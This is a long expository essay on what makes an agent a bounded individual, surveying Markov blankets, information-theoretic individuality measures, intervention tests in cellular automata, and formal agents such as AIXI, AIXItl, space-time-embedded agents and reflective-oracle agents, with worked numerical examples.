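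The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues apply Markov blankets to living things. According to their *free energy principle*, living systems maintain themselves by minimising variational free energy, roughly a measure of how badly a system's internal model accounts for what it senses. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) describes a blanket made of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. These are close to the observations and actions in the standard model of an agent. A blanket doesn't require a membrane, so a brain region or a society could have one.

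*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) gives two models in which it is hard to obtain a Markov blanket just by having no direct connection between the inside and the outside. Both models are out of equilibrium, as living things are, because they depend on a constant flow of energy or matter. The paper traces the assumption that a blanket exists wherever there is no direct connection to the founding literature on the free energy principle, which took its intuitions from networks without loops.

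A much simpler case shows how the condition can fail. Three switches stand in a row. At each tick, the middle switch moves up or down at random, and each outer switch takes the position the middle one had a tick earlier. The outer switches are connected only through the middle one, yet they always match, and the middle switch's present position doesn't help predict theirs. Given that position, the probability that both are up is 1/2, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4, so the outer switches are not independent given the middle one's present position.

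It holds again if b includes the middle switch's past positions as well as its present one. But if whole histories count, blankets can be too easy to find. In the Game of Life, cells directly affect only their neighbours. If a separate coin toss sets each cell's starting state, then given the history of a ring two cells thick around any square patch of the grid, the history of the patch is independent of everything beyond the ring. A ring one cell thick isn't enough, because its cells have neighbours on both sides and their history can link the two. The patch may contain a glider, half a glider or nothing at all, and any glider in it will soon travel out, so this blanket bounds a fixed region of the grid rather than the pattern moving through it.

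### Does the blanket belong to the thing or to the model?

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature confuses two uses of Markov blankets. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for reasoning with a network of variables that a modeller has chosen. If the modeller leaves the alarm out of the network, Gloria's call has a different blanket, even though nothing in the house or the street has changed. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. They say the mathematics of the first use does not establish the second, which needs further philosophical premises.

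Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that the two kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings, one static and the other changing over time. Similarly, he argues, 1 is the same number whether we are working with natural numbers or real numbers, even though there are infinitely many real numbers between 1 and 2 and no natural numbers. He also denies that the free energy principle has to describe real boundaries. In his view, scientific models are useful fictions, and a blanket is part of a scientist's model of an organism's boundary, though evidence can show that one such model is better than another.

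This answers the complaint about the mathematics but concedes much of the objection, because if blankets are parts of models, finding one does not by itself show that nature has a boundary there. Ramstead's appeal to evidence still gives a modeller a reason to prefer the cell membrane to a random surface through the cytoplasm.

Other commentators disagree about how much this matters. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) treats the two kinds of blanket as ends of a continuum, with useful positions between them. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that an organism has to represent its own boundary to work out what its actions cause, and therefore locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than Bruineberg and colleagues and doubts that Friston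 blankets would achieve what their proponents want even if everyone accepted them.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, holds a related view about agents in general, that the split between agent and environment exists only in a zoomed-out description of the world. For example, suppose a laptop runs a program that multiplies 12 by 5, adds 3 and shows 63 on the screen. A person across the desk can read the 63 but not the voltages in the transistors, and the exact positions of the molecules in that person's body don't affect the program. The noise between the laptop and the person wipes out nearly all the detail, so only summaries get through. The laptop's output is the summary of it that matters to distant things, and its input is the summary of distant things that matters to it. A description that followed every voltage and molecule would not contain a split between agent and environment.

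Wentworth's account allows for leaks, such as the heat from a processor under heavy load, and for some slack in where the boundary goes. One could draw a person's boundary at the eye or at the optic nerve, since both carry much the same information about distant objects. The boundary still isn't arbitrary. Temperature, too, exists only in a zoomed-out description of molecules, yet one cup of tea can in fact be hotter than another. Whether the detail is lost between a laptop and its user is also a matter of fact.

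### Information carried from past to future

Krakauer and colleagues start from persistence. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future, and that it can do so to a greater or lesser degree. Let Sₙ be the state of a candidate system at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment. They use three measures, all built from mutual information:

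- A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), how much the system's present state reveals about its next state
- A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), how much the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment's
- nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), how much the environment's state adds for someone who already knows the system's

They call A* organismal individuality, A colonial individuality and nC environmental determination.

The smallest useful case is a one-bit system whose environment is a neighbouring bit. Suppose the two bits are fair and independent at each step, so all four combinations are equally likely.

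| How the system gets its next value | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It copies its own last value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It copies its neighbour's last value | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It takes the value 1 if exactly one of the two was 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first bit carries one bit of information about its own past and does not depend on its surroundings. The second carries one bit about its surroundings and none about its own past. In the third case, XOR, neither the bit's past nor its surroundings predicts its next value alone, but together they determine it exactly. Krakauer and colleagues associate this kind of dependence with colonies and give microbes as an example of organisms that rely on continual interaction with their environment.

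The measures depend on which states occur and how often, so two systems with the same wiring can get different scores. If the two bits always have the same value instead of being independent, a system that copies its neighbour gets the same next value as one that copies itself, so its A* is 1 and its nC is 0. A bit that is always 0 scores zero on all three measures because there is nothing to predict.

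The measures also don't settle where a system ends, because neither A* nor A can fall as the system grows. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper by the same team, proposed adding variables to the system until further additions no longer improve its prediction of its own future. But this rule would join two unrelated bits on opposite sides of the world, each of which copies its own last value, because each bit has an A* of 1 and the pair has an A* of 2.

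The 2020 version acknowledges that precise boundaries would require a penalty on system size. But a fixed penalty per variable doesn't separate this pair. If the penalty is half a bit, either bit alone scores 0.5 and the two together score 1. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter condition: an individual must predict its own future better than any of its parts does, and any addition must make the prediction worse. Whether this excludes the pair depends on how prediction is scored. The pair scores higher than either bit in total bits, but as a share of what there is to predict, all three score 100%, so the pair does no better than its parts and is excluded.

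The number of possible boundaries also poses a practical difficulty. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that a world of n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is more than a billion for just 30 variables.

Researchers have nonetheless applied measures of this kind to real cells. *Community First Theory* reports on dividing *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. In the early phase, soon after division, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the middle phase, with eight cells present, 27% had futures that their own states largely determined, and some of the coupling returned before the next division. Each cell has its own membrane between divisions, so a test for membranes would find the same kind of boundary in both phases. The information measure instead reflects how much a cell's future depends on its siblings.

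### What a disturbance changes

Exact copies are a problem for any test based only on contents. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) states the problem using *algorithmic complexity*. The algorithmic complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the record can output it. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. If x and y are exact copies, K(x|y) and K(y|x) are both tiny, because the program only has to output its input.

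By this measure, two copies of a photograph on two phones are practically the same object. But if somebody edits one copy, the edit affects what that phone shows tomorrow and doesn't affect what the other phone shows. Doubrovinski uses this difference to tell copies apart.

He works with cellular automata, which are grids like the Game of Life. A *window* is a finite set of cells at one moment. He considers replacing its contents with each possible alternative in turn, leaving the rest of the grid alone, and running the rule forward. The window *transmits* to a later window if a program of at most k bits can locate the later window and, for at least three-quarters of the replacements, the replacement can be recovered from the later window with at most k further bits. Two windows are *separated* if, for at least three-quarters of the replacements, the later one carries at most k bits about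 the replacement.

A *lineage* is a series of windows, one per step, whose contents change by at most k bits at a time and which transmit to all their successors. Two lineages belong to one individual if disturbances can pass between them, directly or through other lineages. An individual can therefore persist while all its parts are replaced. In the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, workers replace a ship's planks one at a time and build a second ship from the old ones. On Doubrovinski's account, one individual has become two, and there is no further fact about which is the original.

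He also proves that watching a system is not enough. In one example, each cell in a row holds two bits. The first bits contain two copies of a pattern, some distance apart, and the second bits are all 0. Under one rule, nothing changes. Under another, the first bits stay put while the second bits shift one cell to the right at each step. Because the second bits are all 0, the two systems look identical forever, so no statistic of the undisturbed run, including A* or a Markov blanket, could tell them apart. But if someone changes the second bits of the left-hand copy, the change stays there under the first rule and reaches the right-hand copy under the second.

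Doubrovinski's main example is the *parity rule*. A cell is live (1) at the next step if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are live now, and dead (0) otherwise. If we start with one live cell, after one step there are four, directly above, below, left and right of it. At the next step, the starting cell has four live neighbours and each cell diagonal to it has two. Both numbers are even, so those cells are dead, and the only live cells are the four that lie two places from the start in the same four directions. The same cancellation happens after 4, 8 and 16 steps and so on. Because the rule treats every live cell independently and then adds up the results, it copies larger patterns in the same way.

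He proves that a square parent with sides of q cells becomes four separate individuals by step q. Each is a square window that moves away from the start in one of the four directions, at one cell per step. Nothing can travel faster than that under the parity rule, so a disturbance to one window can never reach another. Each window always contains enough information to reconstruct the parent, and it contains an exact copy whenever the number of steps is a power of two no smaller than q. The split into four holds for values of k from some fixed constant up to about q², the number of bits in the parent.

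That proof follows four windows that Doubrovinski picked out. He also lets the definitions find the parent's descendants, and proves that at large powers of two all of them lie at the four fronts. He conjectures, but does not prove, that they form exactly four individuals at every step from q onwards. The work is a preprint dated 24 November 2026. According to its declaration on AI use, Doubrovinski contributed several of the central ideas and directed the revisions, while Anthropic's model Claude formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text. Anyone can check the copying by hand, as above, but the longer proofs need independent review.

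A larger limitation is that the theorem holds for every parent, including a square of blank cells. The test can track the descendants of a chosen region, but under the parity rule it gives no reason to choose one region over another. Doubrovinski addresses this with a condition called *autonomy*, which requires that disturbances to the cells around a window have almost no effect on its descendant. For a four-by-four square, disturbances to the two surrounding rings do not affect the right-hand window at steps 8 and 16, but at step 10 they can affect all 16 of its bits. Every other four-by-four square on the grid behaves the same way.

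Autonomy would single out particular regions only if the grid had real boundaries. A random disturbance will usually break open a membrane that is just a pattern of cell states. If the rule makes certain cells inert, the boundary is there from the start, and finding it doesn't require a theory of information. Doubrovinski concludes that a useful example, which he has not yet constructed, would need a membrane that repairs itself after damage. He connects this self-repair with autopoiesis.

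### Does a unit have to be in one piece?

The ants in a colony are physically separate, and Krakauer and colleagues note that colonies may also divide into groups that are not next to each other. Most workers never reproduce, but the colony as a whole can adapt because a few ants reproduce and the rest work. None of the measures A*, A and nC includes distance, so a colony spread over several nests could score as highly as one in a single mound, and could be spatially individuated without being contiguous.

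Things can also be contiguous without being a unit. Two strangers pressed together on a crowded train occupy one connected region but are still two organisms.

Doubrovinski requires each descendant window to be connected, meaning that a chain of cells links its parts, with each cell able to influence the next in a single step. When influence passes only between neighbouring cells, a connected window is a contiguous one. Without this requirement, the parity rule would produce descendants made from parts of two separate individuals. The outer halves of the left-hand and right-hand windows together have as many cells as the parent, a short program can locate them, and they contain enough information to reconstruct the parent, so they would count as a descendant.

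This doesn't rule out the colony, because an individual can consist of several lineages. Each ant could be one lineage, and the colony would be one individual if disturbances passed between the ants. But a disturbance to one ant passes to another only if the second ant's later state contains nearly all the information about it, and an ant that follows a scent trail learns very little about the ant that laid it. With a strict threshold, the colony would probably count as many individuals.

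### How a glider fares

A glider does fairly well on some of these tests. Its live cells at each step produce those at the next, and the dead cells around them help keep the pattern going, so one can describe a glider as producing itself, but it has no means of repair. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, used the Game of Life to study autopoiesis in 2004.

A glider in empty space gets a perfect score on the information measure. It passes through four shapes in a fixed order, so its present shape fully determines its next one. If all four shapes are equally likely at the start, the present shape provides 2 bits of information about the next, and the surroundings add none. This assumes that we have already decided to follow the moving pattern rather than a fixed patch of the grid.

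Doubrovinski's test is inconclusive for the glider. Only 16 of the 512 ways to fill a three-by-three block are gliders, so most disturbances replace the glider with something else. The block also holds only 9 bits, which may be too few to matter compared with the unspecified constants in his definitions.

A glider does not reason, whatever its score. It keeps no record of what it has passed, and it travels in the same direction until something hits it. Nor does the catalyst in the 1974 simulation reason, which maintains a membrane without making any choices. The Markov blanket condition concerns only which variables are independent of which, so the inside could be a single switch or a human brain.

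The information measure comes closest to capturing a resource, because a unit with an A* of 1,000 bits must be able to store at least 1,000 bits. But A* can be the same for a unit that only stores bits and one that calculates with them. A memory chip that holds 1,000 random bits and never changes them has an A* of exactly 1,000 bits. So does a processor with 1,000 bits of state, if all its states are equally likely and each one fully determines a next state that no other state leads to.

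## Can an agent be bounded in one sense and not in the other?

Theories of choice under limited resources start with an agent already defined, and tests for a distinct unit mostly don't consider what the unit can compute. This doesn't prove limited resources and a boundary are independent, because both kinds of theory could be leaving out a connection between them. A better test is to look for agents that have one but not the other. Researchers have defined several, all based on AIXI or on attempts to repair it.

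### AIXI, term by term

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k, it sends an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. The reward is a number, such as 1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. AIXI has a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action in one line:

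aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- Each q is a program that might be AIXI's environment. It takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A program that disagrees with what AIXI has already received drops out of the sum.
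- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle to the end of AIXI's life.
- Each Σ(or) averages over what the environment might send next, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because AIXI will see each reply before it chooses again.
- The arg max at the front returns the action that begins the best plan.

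Suppose AIXI has one cycle left, must pull one of two levers, and has only two programs that fit its experience so far. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, only the left lever gives a reward, of 1. In the second, which is 12 bits long, only the right lever gives a reward, of 5. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right one. If the second program were one bit longer, its probability would fall to 1/9 and AIXI would pull the left lever.

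No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation, because infinitely many programs fit any experience and some of them run forever without producing their next output. Hutter describes AIXI as limit-computable, which means that a computer could output a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, though nobody could tell when it had settled. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI may be harder to compute than this unless we accept nearly optimal actions.

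AIXI therefore has no limits on time, memory or computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the upper bound of a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. But AIXI lacks information, because it starts without knowing which environment it is in. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gives an example in which an agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. Unlimited computation doesn't help if the agent has no information about which action leads where. Hutter also defines a simpler agent that knows its environment from the start, so it has no limits on time, memory, computation or information, at least when the environment involves no chance.

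Both agents have a precisely defined interface with the environment. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one, and the environment writes observations and rewards on the other. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations. The work tapes are "mutually inaccessible", and the inside of the agent consists of exactly what is on its work tape.

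AIXI isn't located anywhere in its world. No cell on the environment's tapes holds any part of it, and the environment can affect it only by sending the next observation and reward. AIXI is like Alexei, who plays the video game without existing in it. It is divided from its environment but has no location there, so it meets only one of the two requirements for having a boundary of its own.

### Limits without a location

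Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. Its designer chooses a maximum program length l, a maximum running time t per cycle and a maximum proof length.

Before the first cycle, AIXItl checks every proof of the chosen length. It keeps a program only if one of these proofs shows that the program never overestimates the reward it will earn, then discards any program longer than l bits. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for at most t steps each. Every program returns an action and an estimate of the reward to come, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, AIXItl could choose a bad program's action because the program overestimated its reward.

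Hutter shows that no program within these limits can give a higher estimate and also have a short enough proof that its estimates are not too high. A program without such a proof is excluded, however well it performs. Each cycle also takes time proportional to 2^l × t. If l is 100 bits, about as much as a dozen characters of text, and t is one second, a cycle could take about 4 × 10²² years. Hutter expects checking the proofs at the start to take much longer still.

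AIXItl is resource-bounded but has no location, since its tapes are arranged as in AIXI. Nothing happens in the environment until AIXItl acts, even during those 10²² years. Its time limit is a number the designer chose, not a result of sharing a world with anything else.

Bounded optimality treats time more realistically, because it lets the environment change while the machine is computing. But Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that it also treats the agent and the environment as separate. They set out to remove that separation in stages.

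### Moving the agent into its world

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring begin by combining AIXI's broad range of environments with bounded optimality. At each step, their first agent outputs an action and the program it will use next, within fixed limits of time and memory. Only the agent can rewrite its program.

The second agent is *space-embedded*, meaning its code and memory are part of the environment. At each step, the agent's current program πₜ proposes a next program. The environment receives the proposal and returns πₜ₊₁, the program the agent will use next. πₜ₊₁ could be the proposal with a new observation written into it, or a completely different program. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read and write anything in the agent's memory.

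An outside device with unlimited power still runs πₜ and returns the result immediately. The agent is like a robot that carries its memory card in an open slot, where anyone could change it, while an infinitely fast computer outside the universe runs whatever is on the card. Orseau and Ring set aside all limits on time and memory at this stage, so the agent's computation is unlimited even though its memory has a location in the world.

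The environment can now treat agents differently because of their code, whereas in AIXI's environment rewards can depend on an agent's actions but not on which program chose them. For any agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments.

The third agent is *space-time-embedded*. The environment now computes the agent as well as storing it, and there is no outside device. Orseau and Ring define the best such agent as

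π* = the π₁ of at most l bits that maximises V(π₁),

where

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here πₜ is everything in the agent at step t, including its program and memory. The environment ρ gives the probability that the agent's next contents will be πₜ after a particular history. The utility u is a number between 0 and 1, γₜ is the weight of step t, and the weights sum to 1. V is the expected weighted utility from then on.

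Orseau and Ring's formula has a single maximum, over the starting program π₁, and then only averages, whereas AIXI's has a maximum in every cycle. After the start, the environment computes the agent's "decisions" from the agent's bits. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whatever selects π₁, such as a team of programmers, makes a genuine choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

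The formula needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. It still limits the length of the starting program to l, since otherwise the best one might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. This limit applies only at the start, and the agent can later grow beyond it.

### A heart in the Game of Life

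Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, 100 by 100 if l is 10,000 bits, and the cells around it can be in any state. A particular pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 once it is gone. Gliders from outside could destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them. If l is large enough, the best starting pattern might have to learn about its surroundings and respond intelligently.

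Suppose we compare two starting patterns. The first leaves its heart exposed, with a 10% chance of losing it at every step. The second builds a wall during the first step, at a 20% risk of losing its heart, and is safe from then on. (The grid's rule is deterministic, so these risks come from not knowing what surrounds the square.) If the weights halve at each step, V is about 0.82 for the exposed heart and 0.80 for the walled one. If each weight is instead 90% of the one before, the values are about 0.47 and 0.80, and the wall is much better. The utility belongs to the formula that ranks patterns, so a pattern could protect its heart without containing any description of that goal.

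The initial square clearly defines what counts as the agent, but that definition may not remain useful. Orseau and Ring write that once the agent and its environment interact, "the boundary between them may quickly blur or disappear". The heart may drift out of its original square. After a thousand steps, a wall around it might consist partly of cells that the agent's pattern produced and partly of debris from passing gliders, and the formula doesn't determine which cells belong to the agent. Orseau and Ring even allow πₜ to cover the whole environment at later steps, in which case the utility could be the number of live cells on the entire grid.

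Being part of a world is therefore different from having a boundary in it. This agent stays on the grid, and the grid's rule limits everything it does, whether or not it keeps a distinct inside. Tracking the heart doesn't restore the boundary, because the heart is only the part that has to survive and doesn't include everything that helps it survive. We would need a test from outside the theory to draw the boundary, such as tracing where disturbances spread. Orseau and Ring list where the agent's boundary lies among the questions their framework makes it possible to discuss, but they don't try to answer it.

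The framework has other gaps, which are good reasons to doubt that its equation will help anyone build an agent, but the equation still serves as an example of an agent without a lasting boundary. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the framework gives no way to calculate its numerical values, and so can't be the basis for solving the problems of embedded agents. Wyeth and Hutter think it captures all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring themselves say we know far too little about ρ, which for a real agent would be our universe.

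### What an agent without a location cannot represent

Orseau and Ring argue that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its memory or its computing device. They say that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel Machine can't predict such changes. The Gödel Machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Outsiders could be allowed to submit new code to it together with a proof, but this covers only changes that the machine accepts.

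AIXI can represent many kinds of damage to a body. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its parts. If its arm breaks, some program q will describe a world in which commands to the arm have no effect. Hutter argues that the robot would maintain itself, because a malfunction would reduce its reward. He sees a difficulty with batteries, because the robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, with too little time to learn from the mistake. He thinks robots will need some built-in abilities to survive, much as animals have reflexes.

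Damage to whatever does the choosing is different, because AIXI's formula doesn't account for it. Suppose the robot has two decisions left. In the first, option A gives a reward of 5 but rewires the robot's processor so that it will choose the worst action next time. Option B gives 3 and leaves the processor alone. In the second decision, the best action gives 4 and the worst gives 0. AIXI's formula takes the max at that step whatever happens to the processor, so it values A at 5 + 4 = 9 and B at 3 + 4 = 7. The robot chooses A and ends up with 5, when it could have had 7.

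AIXI might still avoid this mistake if it gave enough weight to a program in which the first option makes every later reward 0, whatever the robot does. It would then make the right choice because of a false belief about the world. The robot could acquire this belief by watching other robots ruin themselves, but it could hardly learn it from its own case, since the damage would already be done. So an agent without a location need not always ignore threats to its hardware. It can learn that some actions lead to low rewards, but it can't represent a change in how it chooses as the reason.

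Upgrades pose a similar problem. If a robot with limited computing power planned with AIXI's formula, it would see no benefit in a processor that let it make better choices, because the formula already assumes it will make the best ones. A space-time-embedded agent can do better in principle because ρ includes the device that runs it. A good starting program may therefore improve that device through its actions.

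### Putting AIXI among its own hypotheses

An obvious way to give AIXI a place in its world is to make it predict its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter study this version, which they call *joint AIXI*. Each hypothesis in ordinary AIXI takes the agent's actions as input and predicts only what the environment sends back, whereas in joint AIXI it must predict the actions too.

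Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment that returns the bit the agent has just sent. Ordinary AIXI learns to predict this environment, but they prove that joint AIXI never does for some infinite sequences of actions. Infinitely often, the probability it assigns to the correct bit falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. This happens because a hypothesis can lose weight by mispredicting the agent's actions even when it predicts the environment perfectly.

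Rescaling the probabilities removes much of the difficulty. Some programs stop without producing another bit, so the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict any computable environment that involves no chance and keeps running, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this extends to environments with chance. The negative result is also limited because it depends on a sequence of actions that no program could generate. Joint AIXI might never act that way, and nobody knows how well it would do if it chose its own actions.

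The deeper problem is that AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed *reflective oracles* to deal with this kind of mismatch. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 on input h greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle.

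*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an apparent paradox with a machine that asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, so the answer was wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer was wrong again. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, and the contradiction disappears. For a similar machine that asks about 0.7, the oracle would be consistent if it answered yes 30% of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can satisfy all such conditions at once.

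With a reflective oracle, one can define a version of AIXI in which the agent and its possible environments are all machines that consult the same oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, and those worlds can include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach. They note that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program could approximate the agent better the longer it ran. They say the main limitation is that the agent, though on a level with its environment, is still computationally unbounded.

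Considering worlds that contain other agents like itself doesn't necessarily give an agent a location, because it can still treat its own choices as coming from outside those worlds. Wyeth and Hutter discuss reflective AIXI as an embedded version of AIXI, but Meulemans and colleagues describe the earlier work with reflective oracles as concerned with "decoupled" agents, whose policies remain separate from the environment.

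Meulemans and colleagues replace the pair of machines with a single program, which they call a *universe*. It produces the agent's actions and observations in turn on one output tape. The agent has to work out which universe it lives in, including what it will do itself. In some versions, the agent plans only a few steps ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour for later steps. Such an agent could in principle represent the rewired processor correctly, as a change in its own future actions.

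They also propose a new oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions. A standard reflective oracle has to distribute the probability that a machine never answers among the possible answers, and can do so arbitrarily. The new oracle leaves that probability unassigned. The tradeoff is that a machine can ask it only a limited number of questions for each bit of output, so the agent can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. The computation may still be infinite, so this is not a resource limit in the ordinary sense.

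An agent with unlimited computing power can act differently if it sees itself as part of the world. Suppose two copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has an expected payoff of p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating is better by this calculation if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Meulemans and colleagues defend this reasoning, which treats one's own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. More computing power would not settle their disagreement with causal decision theorists, who reply that the choice has no effect on the copy, so defecting is better whatever the copy does.

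### Does it matter that nobody could build them?

The table compares these agents. "Unlimited" refers to computation and memory, since nearly all of them begin without full information about their environment.

| Agent | Resource limits | Definite interface | Location in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Unlimited | Yes | None |
| AIXItl | The designer limits program length, time and proofs | Yes | None |
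| Space-embedded agent | Unlimited | Not needed | Code and memory inside, computing outside |
| Space-time-embedded agent | The environment sets them after the start | Not needed, and the starting edge may vanish | Wholly inside |
| Reflective AIXI | Unlimited | Yes | None of its own, though its worlds can contain similar agents |
| Embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues | Unlimited computation, with limited oracle questions in one version | Yes | Part of the universe's program, but in no specified region |

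One could object that these agents are only mathematical. Nobody can build AIXI, a reflective oracle, or a computer outside the universe. Every agent anyone has built has limited resources and is somewhere in the world, so the separate columns might describe differences that never occur.

The objection is correct about what we can build. Hutter reports that MC-AIXI-CTW, a practical approximation of AIXI, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error without being given the rules. Unlike AIXI, it had limited time and memory, and it ran on a physical computer that somebody could have unplugged. The theory behind it still placed the agent outside its environment, so a working program can have a location that the model used to design it leaves out.

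Whether limits imply a boundary is partly a question of logic, and one consistent counterexample is enough to settle that part. AIXItl has limits but no location, so limits don't logically require a location. The space-time-embedded agent has limits and a location but can lose its boundary, so limits and a location together don't guarantee a boundary either.

The reverse case is an agent with unlimited resources and a boundary of its own. AIXI has an interface and no resource limits, but it isn't an example because it has no location. Meulemans and colleagues come closer by showing how to combine a program for an agent and a program for its surroundings into one universe, with an oracle available to both. Nothing in the mathematics prevents the agent in such a universe from being inside a robot with a solid shell, fixed sensors and fixed motors. This is an inference from their construction,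 as they don't describe such a robot. The robot would have a clear inside and outside and unlimited computation, in a universe with very different laws from ours.

These examples show that inferring an agent's boundary from its limited resources, or the reverse, requires a further premise about the kind of world the agent is in. They don't show whether the laws of our own world allow the same combinations.

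## Does either kind of boundedness bring the other with it?

AIXItl has limited resources but no location, and a robot with a solid shell and unlimited computation is mathematically possible. In a world like ours, though, having a location might force an agent to have limited resources, and having limited resources might lead it to develop a boundary. These are separate claims, and each needs a premise that is easy to overlook.

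### From a location to limited memory

Demski and Garrabrant argue that being part of the world limits what an agent can know. Their robot, Emmy, is part of her world, so she must be smaller than it and therefore can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. Alexei is outside his video game, so he can hold the whole game in his head.

If this is right, Emmy can't learn in the standard Bayesian way, which is to start with a large collection of possible worlds and rule out those that conflict with her observations. She can't store even one complete possible world, so the true world is missing from her hypotheses. Many proofs about how well Bayesian agents learn assume that it is among them.

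In a finite world, the argument works by counting states. Suppose a world has ten cells, each with the value 0 or 1, and an agent consists of four of them. The world has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states and the agent has 2⁴ = 16. The agent therefore can't have a different state for each state of the world, and each of its states is compatible with 64 states of the world.

In an infinite world, a part doesn't have to be smaller than the whole. Suppose the world is an endless row of cells numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent is the even-numbered cells. If each cell 2n has the same value as cell n, so that cell 2 matches cell 1 and cell 4 matches cell 2, then reading the agent's cells in order gives the value of every cell in the world, including the agent's own. If signals moved only one cell per step, the agent couldn't keep this copy up to date, because a change in cell n would take n steps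 to reach cell 2n. But it would have enough storage. To conclude that an agent is too small to store the world because it is part of that world, we also have to assume that the agent is finite.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a formal version of the argument that includes this assumption. They study continual learning, in which a system never stops adapting. Researchers often motivate this work by saying that the world is bigger than the agent, and some model this by explicitly capping the agent's capacity. Lewandowski and colleagues instead derive the limit from the fact that the agent is inside its environment.

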